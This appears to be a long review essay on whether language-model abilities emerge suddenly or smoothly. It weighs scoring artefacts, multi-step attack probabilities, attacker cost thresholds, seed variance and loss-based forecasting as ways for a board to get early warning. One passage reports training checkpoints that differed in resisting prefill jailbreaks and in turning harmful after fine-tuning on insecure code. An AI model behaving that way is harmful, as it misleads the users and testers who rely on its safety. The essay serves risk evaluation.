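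The Stanford researchers had the GPT-3 family multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. When they scored only perfect answers, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that every model in the family was above chance even under the all-or-nothing score. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer, roughly as expected if the chances of getting each digit right are multiplied together.

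Because the answers stayed the same, the change in scoring must have smoothed the curve. It is less clear what the smoother curve means. If the right answer is 5,321, edit distance counts one mistake in 5,322 and one in 9,321, although 9,321 is much further off. A model can also earn partial credit for a number of the right length with a plausible first digit before it has learned to carry. So part of the early improvement may come from learning what answers look like, which is not quite the same as starting to learn addition.

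Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, larger models also gave fewer extreme probabilities, which by itself lowers the loss. The probabilities of the right and wrong options diverged only at the scale where the scores jumped. So a falling loss doesn't always mean that the ability has begun to form.

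They also tried scores that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases of an answer with those of a reference answer. The jumps remained on the three tasks they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues object that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp scores themselves. In their simulations, both scores fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it is based partly on matching four-word sequences and a three-word answer has none. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that a score that gives some partial credit is not necessarily smooth.

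### Which scores show the jumps

Most of the other models were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. They argued that jumps caused by the models should appear under every reasonable scoring method, while jumps caused by the scoring should cluster under a few harsh methods.

To search for jumps automatically, they used a measure from the BIG-Bench project that divides the total rise in a score by the typical step between one model size and the next. Scores of 0, 20, 40 and 60 give a value of 3, while scores of 0, 1, 2 and 60 give 60. At most 5 of the 39 scoring methods they analyzed showed possible jumps. The emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand appeared under 4 methods, and more than 92% of them appeared under two, exact match and the multiple-choice rule.

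That 92% is the paper's most quoted figure, and it is easy to read too much into it. If BIG-Bench scores most of its tasks by those two methods, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The more telling test was to rescore the same model on the same task. They could do this for Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available. They chose tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice rule, switched to the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. (On other models, jumps have survived the Brier score, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports.)

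Schaeffer and colleagues also worry that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families, some combinations will look like jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though their own figures multiply to about 88,000. Either number is large enough to raise this concern, particularly for tasks with few questions.

### Making jumps on purpose

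The remaining experiments used networks that process images. Researchers had not reported sudden abilities in these networks, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce them by changing only the scoring.

The researchers trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. As the networks grew, their average error fell smoothly. The researchers then switched to a score they devised, the share of images whose error was below a chosen cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the networks appeared to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly.

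In another experiment, networks learned to recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size, but when a network had to classify every character in a short sequence correctly to get any credit, scores stayed flat at first and then rose steeply. A similar effect appeared with handwritten digits, and it was strongest when the plot included only a few network sizes.

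This shows that scoring can produce a jump where the underlying progress is smooth. It is weaker evidence about language models, because similar jumps there could have a different cause. The researchers who ran the photograph and character tests could also choose the cutoff after seeing the results.

### Seeing it coming

The scoring view is encouraging for anyone who wants early warning. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quotes Schaeffer on artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across the board: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The article goes further and tells readers not to worry about stumbling onto such a system.

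The paper recommends that researchers who want to forecast prefer smooth scores. If they care about an all-or-nothing result, it recommends collecting enough data to measure small success rates.

Suppose a cyberattack has 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and five models released at six-month intervals complete each step with the probabilities in the table. If the steps are independent, the models would complete the whole attack in about 0, 0, 0, 4 and 21 of 100 attempts. If the company's threshold is 20 in 100, a board that saw only complete attacks would get its first sign at the fourth release, six months before the fifth crosses the threshold. A board that also saw the share of individual steps completed would see that share rise from 50% to 70% at the second release, 18 months before the crossing. This advantage grows with the length of the attack. It depends on the testers having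 identified the right steps, and on the board being willing to act before any attack has succeeded in testing.

On the scoring view, a board that sees a row of zeros or an apparent jump on an all-or-nothing test should ask for the partial results, the number of attempts and the sizes of the models in between. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends switching to a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking inside the network for measures that changed before the score did. A jump that remains after all of these checks should be taken much more seriously.

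### What the paper does not show

The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, called the choice of score "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version is more cautious. It calls the choice "possibly responsible" for some of them and states that nothing in the paper should lead readers to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

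The authors could not rescore answers from PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla because those models were private. Their analysis therefore leaves out Word in Context, perhaps the most striking evidence for sudden jumps.

They also allow that other explanations may hold alongside theirs. One is that the scaling law bends at certain sizes. Another is that language consists of many separate small skills, and a task becomes possible once a network is large enough to have learned all the skills the task requires. The paper does not try to explain jumps during the training of a single network, such as grokking. By late 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, had concluded that scoring explains some but not all reported cases.

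Others have been less careful. CSET notes that the US House science committee wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked Wei and colleagues' paper. The textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the underlying measures as following a smooth power law across scales, presenting a curve assumed for convenience in the derivation as a finding.

The larger gap for a board is that Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth scores after other researchers had found the jumps. They also chose them for tasks with known right answers, such as sums, where it is easy to count the wrong digits. CSET asks whether anyone could do the same in advance for something complicated, such as an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Groups of researchers, some with access to a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours drawing up and scoring plans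 for a biological attack, to find out whether the model helped. CSET thinks there may be a simple continuous measure that would show at what scale a future model would make a significant difference to those plans, but that developing one would not be straightforward.

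## The case that smooth progress can still bring sudden danger

People who hold the consequence view accept most of what Schaeffer and colleagues argued about scoring, but don't think it should reassure anyone much. Harm usually requires a whole task to succeed, so an all-or-nothing score measures what people fear, and the risk stays the same if the results are graphed with a smoother score.

### What partial credit is worth

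Wei, first author on the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replies to the scoring argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* with the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The person asking wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit does little to test whether the model can add, and that any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) explains the Stanford argument with a similar sum: for 100 + 278, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. Both points can be right, because a forecaster learns something from a near miss even though it doesn't help someone who needs the sum.

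Most attackers, like the person who needs the sum, need the whole task done correctly. A ransomware gang that gets through 19 of 20 stages and then fails to encrypt anything has nothing to sell. This is less true of some other harms. An intruder who stops halfway may still leave with stolen passwords, and a nearly correct laboratory protocol may be enough for someone who can spot the mistake. For harms like these, partial credit measures some of the danger directly.

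Wei concedes that a smooth measure would matter a great deal if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His own team had measured the loss of small models and couldn't use it to predict when the scores would rise.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak offers the analogy of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly as her usual jump approaches one metre. Anyone measuring her jumps would have seen the progress. Barak adds that many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, are like several hurdles in a row, where failing one can throw off everything after it.

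### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose an attack takes 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If the model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes the attack with probability *p*²⁰, by the exact-match formula with steps in place of tokens.

| Success rate on each step | Average failed steps out of 20 | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
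| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 98% | 0.4 | 67% |

The step scores rise by 10 points, then 5, then 3. A director who saw only those scores would probably think that progress was levelling off. But the chance of a successful attack rises by 11 points, then 24, then 31. The smooth score can therefore be rising most slowly when the danger is growing fastest, which makes it a poor early-warning measure.

None of this is a jump in the strict sense. A company that ran the whole attack often enough would see the score rise from 1% to 12% to 36%, and 12% is high enough to notice. The claim is only that a model can improve for years with almost no effect on the risk, and that the risk then becomes serious over a comparatively short period.

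### When an attack starts to pay

Attackers also decide whether an attack is worth attempting, and that decision can turn a gradual rise in the success rate into a sudden rise in attacks. Suppose each attempt at the 20-step attack costs a criminal $5,000, including the risk of getting caught, and a success brings in $40,000. The criminal breaks even when 12.5% of attempts succeed.

With a model that is 90% reliable on each step, the attack succeeds 12.2% of the time and the criminal loses about $140 per attempt on average. At 91%, it succeeds 15.2% of the time and he earns about $1,070 per attempt, so a gain of one percentage point per step takes him from making no attacks to making as many as he can.

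The cost of an attempt can fall while the model stays the same. If it halves, the break-even rate falls to 6.25%, and a model that is 88% reliable on each step already succeeds more often than that. A model that tested as harmless at release could become worth using for crime a year later because computing got cheaper, even though its ability scores stayed the same.

Real attackers would start at different times because they differ in their costs and in what they hope to gain. Some, such as a government's hackers, may not care about profit at all.

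### Skills that combine

The 20-step example treats the attack as a known list of steps. Sudden effects can also come from a model combining skills it learned separately.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, saw this happen in small image-generating models. They trained the models on pictures of objects that varied in shape, colour and size, left some combinations out, and tested whether the models could draw a missing one, a small blue triangle. The models learned rough shapes and sizes early but kept drawing in red, the most common colour in the training pictures. They learned to make the small triangle blue only around the 40th pass through the data, and the score for getting all three properties right then rose suddenly. A score that added up the three properties climbed more smoothly, and the researchers describe it as "deceptively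 suggesting smooth progress". Schaeffer and colleagues would recommend a score much like this additive one as the better guide.

The researchers also give a simple formula. If a model learns each of *n* skills with probability *p* in each period of training, independently, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after *t* periods is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, the model reaches an even chance of being able to do a one-skill task after 7 periods, a ten-skill task after 26, and a hundred-skill task after 48. So once a model has the basic skills, quite complicated abilities may arrive not long after simpler ones.

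The formula gives less support to suddenness than it seems to. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 29 periods for a hundred combined skills and 21 for a single skill, although Okawa and colleagues describe the learning of combined abilities as much sharper. The climb looks abrupt because the combined ability first stays below 10% for 36 periods, compared with one for a single skill.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use scaling laws to predict how a model's ability to combine skills grows with scale. They assume that understanding a passage of text takes a few skills drawn at random, and that a tenfold increase in scale halves the part of the loss that isn't due to the unpredictability of language itself. A model that is reasonably good at single skills should then be about as good at pairs of skills after one tenfold increase, and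 at groups of four after another.

On that schedule, a task that combined 16 skills would arrive four tenfold increases after the single skills did, which is a lot of notice, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". But their figures are lower bounds on progress, so the combined skills could arrive sooner. With 10,000 skills there are also about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion groups of four. The model can't have seen most of these combinations in training, and no company could test more than a tiny share. The theory covers only text like the training data, and under it the model may never learn some combinations.

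Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, through reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts earn a reward. The training raised its full-pass rate from near zero to 60–70% on several simulations that combined features it had not seen together, such as a box that both rotates and moves. *OMEGA* (2025) reports much weaker results in mathematics. Training often brought a model above 69% on single skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that skills are easier to combine in code because a programmer can merge modules, while combined mathematics problems need a new strategy. If so, hacking may be more like programming in this respect, though neither experiment tested it.

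The order in which models learn to combine skills may be partly predictable. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learning a number puzzle mastered solutions that split the work evenly between sub-problems before they mastered long, lopsided ones.

A model can also fail to combine skills for reasons that have little to do with the skills themselves. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught models of up to 7 billion parameters simple operations on digits and records. Most of the skills scored 90% or more alone, so two independent skills should have worked together at least 81% of the time. When the model had to apply both in a single request, it succeeded at most 7.6% of the time on average. When the researchers split the work into two requests and passed the first result to the second, it succeeded 88%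 to 100% of the time. The tasks were artificial, but if a dangerous ability had a similar gap, someone could close it after release by changing how they call the model.

### Do the steps really multiply?

The steps of a real attack probably depend on one another, as the tokens of an answer do, and sources disagree about how that affects the figures in the table. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the multiplied success rate as an upper bound, because an error at one step can make the next step harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) says that dependence can push success well above or below that rate.

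Wang and colleagues seem to be right. If every step must succeed, an error that spoils later steps makes no difference, because the run has already failed. As with tokens, a clean run is more likely than the formula predicts when failures cluster in certain runs. If all the failures fell in the same runs, the model would complete the whole attack as often as it completes a single step. Danger would then arrive much earlier than the formula predicts, but no more suddenly than the step scores rise.

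The success rate can also fall below the formula's estimate, for example if defenders react during an attack. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) proves that a model's performance on a long task depends on its error rate on the separate steps and on how closely the situations it meets along the way resemble those in which it practised the steps. Step scores from tidy test conditions may therefore overstate how well a model will do on long tasks.

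Retries are a stronger objection, since a real agent need not give up after one mistake. Suppose it notices every failed step and can retry each one once. The success rates in the table then become 44%, 82%, 95% and 99%, so a model that looked harmless at 80% per step would succeed almost half the time.

Retries also make the rise steeper. To raise the attack's chance of success from 1% to 67%, the error rate per step has to fall tenfold without retries, but only about threefold with one retry per step. Retries therefore make the danger arrive earlier and more suddenly, which supports the consequence view.

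Current agents sometimes fail to recover like this. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did respond, they never removed the faulty information. Because the sample included only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover and go on to succeed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, also describes a "no-recovery bottleneck".

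If recovery is the weak point, a small improvement in it could have large effects. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. An agent makes an error at 3% of its steps, and at each later step an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending the run. Raising the agent's chance of correcting the error at each step from zero to 25% raises its chance of surviving 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. The agent still makes errors at the same rate, so a test of single steps would show no change. Developers are also trying to lower the error rate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) proposes breaking a long task into the smallest possible pieces, so that an agent can focus on one at a time.

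People can also fill gaps in a model's abilities. A skilled hacker can do the two or three steps the model can't and leave it the rest. The danger then arrives earlier, but probably more gradually, because experts need less help from the model than novices do and would benefit first. A test of the model working alone may therefore give warning too late.

Actual harm, however, should lag behind what a model can do and rise more gradually, because criminals have to hear about a new ability, build tools around it and learn to trust it. This delay gives a company extra time after a model crosses the threshold, but no extra warning before it. The delay may also shrink, because a gang that has already built its tools around one model can switch to the next one quickly.

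It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, because few studies separate compounding errors from other causes of failure. *Less Is More* (2026) found that a chatbot that chose its own tools answered 25% of questions about program code correctly, compared with 58% for the same model in another set-up. The authors think compounding errors fit the data, but acknowledge that no experiment isolated them.

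### Which step is holding the attack back

In the table, all 20 steps improve together. Suppose instead that the model is 98% reliable on 19 of them and 5% reliable on the last. The attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If a new model raises the weak step to 90%, the attack succeeds 61% of the time. The average step score rises from 93% to 98%, which a board would see as a routine improvement.

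A board that had tracked the weak step separately would have had a much better indicator, provided the step improved over several releases. Okawa and colleagues could do this because they knew their task had three parts and could measure colour on its own. Barak doubts this is usually possible for real tasks. He writes in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone or anything has solved it.

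Component scores therefore provide warning only if the company knows which component is the bottleneck. A model that scores high on nearly every step but zero on the whole attack should worry a board more than one that scores low on every step, because it may need only one more improvement to succeed. But the testers' list of steps describes one route to the harm. If an attacker finds another route that avoids the weak step, the score on that step will no longer show how close the model is to enabling the harm.

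## Do jumps remain when the scoring is smoother?

The abruptness view and the scoring view disagree about whether a jump in test scores would remain if the same answers were graded with a smoother score, which researchers can check. The result has little bearing on the consequence view.

Papers on both sides use "jump" for two different shapes. One is a bend, where a flat score starts to climb, perhaps slowly. The other is a step, where the score goes from low to high with nothing in between. The flat part of the score doesn't help predict either one, but a company that tests often can catch a slow climb early, which it can't do with a step.

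### Three ways to grade the same exam

The most direct test is in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, where Du and colleagues found that scores on four of their twelve tests stayed near chance until a model's loss fell to about 2.2. The four were MMLU (the broad test of school and professional knowledge on which Gopher jumped), a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. On the other eight, such as trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start of training.

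Du and colleagues regraded MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother scores. One was simply the probability the model placed on the right option. The other was the Brier score in its full form, which for one question is

Brier score = Σ (*y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)²

The sum is over the answer options, where *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gives to option *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The test result is the average over all questions, and lower is better. For a four-option exam whose right answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the test result works out as follows.

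| What the model does on every question | Average probability on the right option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Puts 100% on option A | 25% | 1.50 |
| Puts 25% on each option | 25% | 0.75 |
| Puts 40% on the right option, 20% on each other | 40% | 0.48 |
| Puts 70% on the right option, 10% on each other | 70% | 0.12 |

The answers of the models in the first two rows don't depend on the question, yet the second model has half the Brier score of the first. So only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge of the subject. In the experiment, the Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, because the models were only learning to spread probability more evenly across the answers. Below 2.2, all three scores improved together, so smoother grading didn't remove the turning point.

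Du and colleagues make the same objection to the strongest rescoring evidence against jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues had made the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappear by switching to the Brier score on four tasks, which had two, two, four and five options. If the published scores are averages per option, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than that. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then have nothing to do with the ability being tested. Averaging per option is a guess about their method, but a reasonable one, because one of the smallest model's scores looks too good otherwise.

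### A bend, and on which axis

The result is weaker evidence for sudden abilities than it first appears. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2, which describes a bend rather than a jump, although Berti and colleagues say in their survey that performance in the same experiment improves "abruptly". Someone who holds the scoring view could accept every number in the paper and still deny that there was a jump.

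The horizontal axis is also loss rather than model size. Loss gets harder to reduce as models grow, so a climb that looks steep against loss can take a lot of scaling. If each doubling of compute lowered the loss by 3%, going from 2.2 to 2.0 would take about nine times the compute, which could be spread over several releases.

Size alone did not determine which models improved. Models with 1.5 billion parameters still scored no better than chance on all four tests after up to 500 billion tokens of training, but a model of the same size trained on 3 trillion tokens got below the turning point. This counts against the idea of a critical size, but not against the pattern of scores staying flat and then rising.

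The figure of 2.2 won't apply to other companies' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues also checked their results against Meta's LLaMA models, but only on question answering and common-sense tasks, where scores tend to rise from the start, so the check provides little evidence about the bend. Equal loss also doesn't always mean equal ability. Berti and colleagues cite a case where two models had the same loss but behaved very differently on later tasks, after a change in the kind of text.

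The bend on MMLU might also come from the exam format. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes two ways to ask a multiple-choice question. In one, the model sees the options and picks a letter. In the other, the tester measures the probability the model gives to the text of each answer. A model could know that Paris is the capital of France before it has learned to answer "B", and a smooth score on the letters would not reveal this. Some researchers think MMLU scores jump when models learn the format. But the reading test in Du's experiment was also multiple choice, with worked examples like MMLU's, and scores on it improved from the start. Du's team suspects that difficulty explains the difference. Both explanations could be partly right, and nobody seems to have separated them on these models.

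The best candidate for a jump that appears in a smooth score as models grow is an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), which Berti and colleagues describe. The researchers mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. They found sharp transitions in the loss itself, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose.

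### A null result on software tasks

Fixing bugs is much closer to hacking than answering exam questions is. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) tested four sizes of the CodeGen model, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on 100 cases each of fixing bugs, translating code between programming languages, and writing short descriptions of code changes. They graded the answers by exact match and by smoother scores that measure how similar the text is to a reference answer.

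They then drew the best-fitting straight line through the four results for each task and score, and counted an ability as emergent only if the results lay far from the line. None of the results did, so the researchers concluded they had no evidence of emergence.

The study would have missed most jumps, though. On bug fixing, the exact-match scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1%, so even the largest model could hardly do the task, and there was no ability whose sudden appearance the study could have detected. The threshold for calling a result emergent was also very high, an average distance from the line of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. With these four model sizes, scores of 0, 0, 0 and 80% would have an average distance of about 0.096, so a model family that went from fixing no bugs to fixing four in five would have counted as growing predictably.

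The smoother scores are also unreliable here, because fixed code usually looks much like the faulty code, and a model that returned the bug untouched could still get a fairly good text-similarity score. I would give this study very little weight as evidence for or against jumps.

### The same recipe with a different seed

A number called the random seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it reads its training text. Companies generally train each large model once, so they don't find out what another seed would have produced. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained between 80 and 250 copies of each of their small models using different seeds.

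In one experiment, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. No copy of a single-layer network managed it, however wide the network was. When the researchers made the networks deeper, some copies first succeeded at three layers, and from then on the copies fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that couldn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew, but someone who trains one copy per size will probably see only the most common outcome, which flipped abruptly from failure to success.

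Zhao and colleagues regraded the sums with a smooth measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The copies still fell into two groups, so the split was not a product of all-or-nothing grading.

They found the same pattern in real language models with 0.5 billion parameters. They wiped the last layers of the model and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't produce a valid answer letter. At 10%, some copies stayed near zero and others reached the guessing rate of 25% or better. Above 20%, all 80 were at or above roughly the guessing rate. The loss on MMLU questions also split into two groups at 10%, while the loss on ordinary training text did not. Much of what these copies gained or missed was the ability to answer in the right format, which is far from a dangerous ability.

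Berti and colleagues treat this as a third position in the dispute. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, as the abruptness view holds, but the chance of having it changes smoothly with scale. Suppose that chance is 20% at the smallest of three sizes, 50% at the middle one and 80% at the largest. A company that trains one model of each size has a 32% chance of seeing the ability first appear at the middle size and remain at the largest, and a 32% chance of seeing it only at the largest. About one time in five, the ability would appear at one size and be missing from a larger one.

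So a score of zero may be partly bad luck, and a second model of the same size could pass the test that the first one failed. The chance of success changes smoothly with model size, but measuring it takes many training runs.

Most abilities don't seem to vary this much from seed to seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found very similar progress across seeds on standard tests. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both also had sudden spikes in their loss. But every model still scored no better than guessing on the harder tests, so the study can't show what happens around the point where an ability first appears, which is where Zhao and colleagues found the split.

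The order in which models learn skills may vary less than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports a fairly consistent order across models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including models from different families trained on different data.

### Sudden changes within one training run

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this kind, followed models with 7 and 32 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved throughout training. The researchers gave the models questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the model saw several sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, and then a sum whose correct answer was 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4.

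The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings appeared on other tests, and they persisted when the researchers graded by the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Ordinary benchmarks stayed stable over the same period, so the swings weren't general noise. One further training step barely changed the model's answers. Averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

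These are the sharpest changes in any of the experiments here, but they don't quite show the model gaining new abilities. It could presumably subtract all along, but it switched between subtracting and following the pattern. Wen and colleagues think the two ways of answering compete for limited space in the network, and the latest stretch of training text may decide which one the model uses. This is still a problem for testers, because a test at the wrong point in training would make it look as though the model can't do something it could do 20 billion tokens earlier.

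Some of the changes also affected safety. The researchers took copies of the model from different points in training and gave each the same extra training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Some copies became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. In another comparison, two copies received the same further general training, which included some safety examples. The copy taken at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 53% for resisting attacks in which someone writes the opening words of the model's answer for it, while the copy taken at 4.9 trillion scored 21%.

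Grammar improved more gradually. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities that a model gave to correct and incorrect versions of the same sentence. For most grammar rules, the gap between the two probabilities widened over the same stretch of training in which accuracy improved, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The improvement was therefore real, but the gap didn't start widening any earlier than accuracy started improving.

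Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters, nearly 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3, to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words. The change showed up in the length of its words, the number it spelled correctly and how its vocabulary varied, but not in the loss.

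Hong and Hong regard these measures as continuous, and so as an answer to the scoring view. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so each word is still scored all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues would predict a smooth loss alongside a sudden rise in correct words. The experiment also followed one very small model over training time, so it provides almost no evidence about what happens when a company builds a bigger model.

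### What remains in dispute

Many reported jumps, including GPT-3's in arithmetic, disappear under smoother scoring. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises the work of Schaeffer and colleagues as showing that apparent emergence "largely evaporates" under smooth scores. That is too strong for the whole field, because the MMLU bend, the invented-biographies result and the split between seeds all remained after smoother scoring.

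It is hard to say what percentage of jumps remain when the scoring is smoother. The researchers regraded two of the four tests that stayed flat in Du's experiment, and both kept their turning point. The low count of jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues found in BIG-Bench depends on the threshold they chose. Berti and colleagues point out that Schaeffer's team required a value of 100 on their measure of suddenness, while four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

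Scoring doesn't seem to explain every jump, and abilities don't seem to switch on at a fixed model size. Most of what remains under smoother scoring is either a bend in the trend or a chance outcome whose odds improve smoothly. But nearly all of this evidence comes from harmless tasks and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none of these experiments rescored a test of hacking or weapons-making ability.

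*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes settling whether a jump is genuine by removing every cutoff from the scoring and checking whether the smooth score still has a discontinuity. This is difficult because, as with Gopher and Chinchilla, a steep but continuous rise between two models can look like a discontinuity.

Testing models at more closely spaced sizes would avoid this problem. A developer would train a series of models of increasing size with the same recipe. Before seeing any results, it would choose both an all-or-nothing score and a smooth score for a set of practice hacking exercises. It would then train more models at sizes in between, wherever the smooth score rose most. As the gaps narrow, the largest difference between neighbouring models will shrink if the rise is continuous, but not if it is a step. The developer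 would also need to train models with several random seeds at each size, to tell a step from a lucky run.

Training a series of models, each using 1.5 times the compute of the one below, would take about three times the compute of the largest model alone. Training ten seeds at every size would take about thirty times the compute of the largest model. A smaller experiment would run the same exercises on copies of one large model saved at short intervals during its training. It would show whether a dangerous ability can arrive between one saved copy and the next, but not what happens as models get bigger.

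## Can a smooth measure be read before the ability appears?

A smooth curve helps a board only if it starts to rise before the ability appears, and early enough for the company to act. The 2023 rescoring of GPT-3's arithmetic couldn't show that, because the jump had already happened. Several groups have since tried to forecast abilities from models that lack them. They mostly chose harmless abilities that some larger model already had, so they could check the forecast.

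### Where the forecast gets lost

Loss is the obvious starting point because it falls predictably with scale. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a model's loss on a single exam question becomes its mark for that question. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. For every question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute within each family. A correlation of 1 would mean that more compute always went with a better score.

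Turning the loss into a mark takes four steps.

1. The tester takes the loss on the right answer, −ln *p*, where *p* is that answer's probability among everything the model might write.
2. Reversing the logarithm gives *p* itself.
3. The tester ignores everything except the listed options and divides *p* by their total probability. The result is the right option's share.
4. The model gets the mark if the right option has the largest share.

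On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 did not lower the correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. After step 3 only 40% were still above 0.75, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The problem at step 3 comes from the probability the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options and a small model gives each of them a probability of 1%. A larger model gives 2% to the right one and 6% to the wrong one. The loss on the right answer improves from 4.6 to 3.9, but the right option's share drops from 50% to 25%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Larger models tend to put more probability on the wrong options as well as the right one, presumably because they have learned what kind of answer belongs there. The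 size of the increase on the wrong options varies by orders of magnitude, even between questions with the same *p*.

Step 4 adds a similar problem. With four options, a 40% share for the right answer is the largest if the other 60% is split evenly among the three wrong options, but not if one wrong option has all of it.

This is a problem for the scoring view, which Schaeffer argued for as first author of the 2023 paper. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, is calculated from the shares, so it can't recover what was lost in step 3. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately enough to forecast.

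### Counting rare successes

A hacking exercise isn't multiple choice, so it avoids the trouble that wrong options cause. But there may be many ways into a network, so there is no single right answer whose probability a tester could look up. Hu and colleagues give this as one reason for measuring success directly, by letting a model attempt each question up to 100,000 times.

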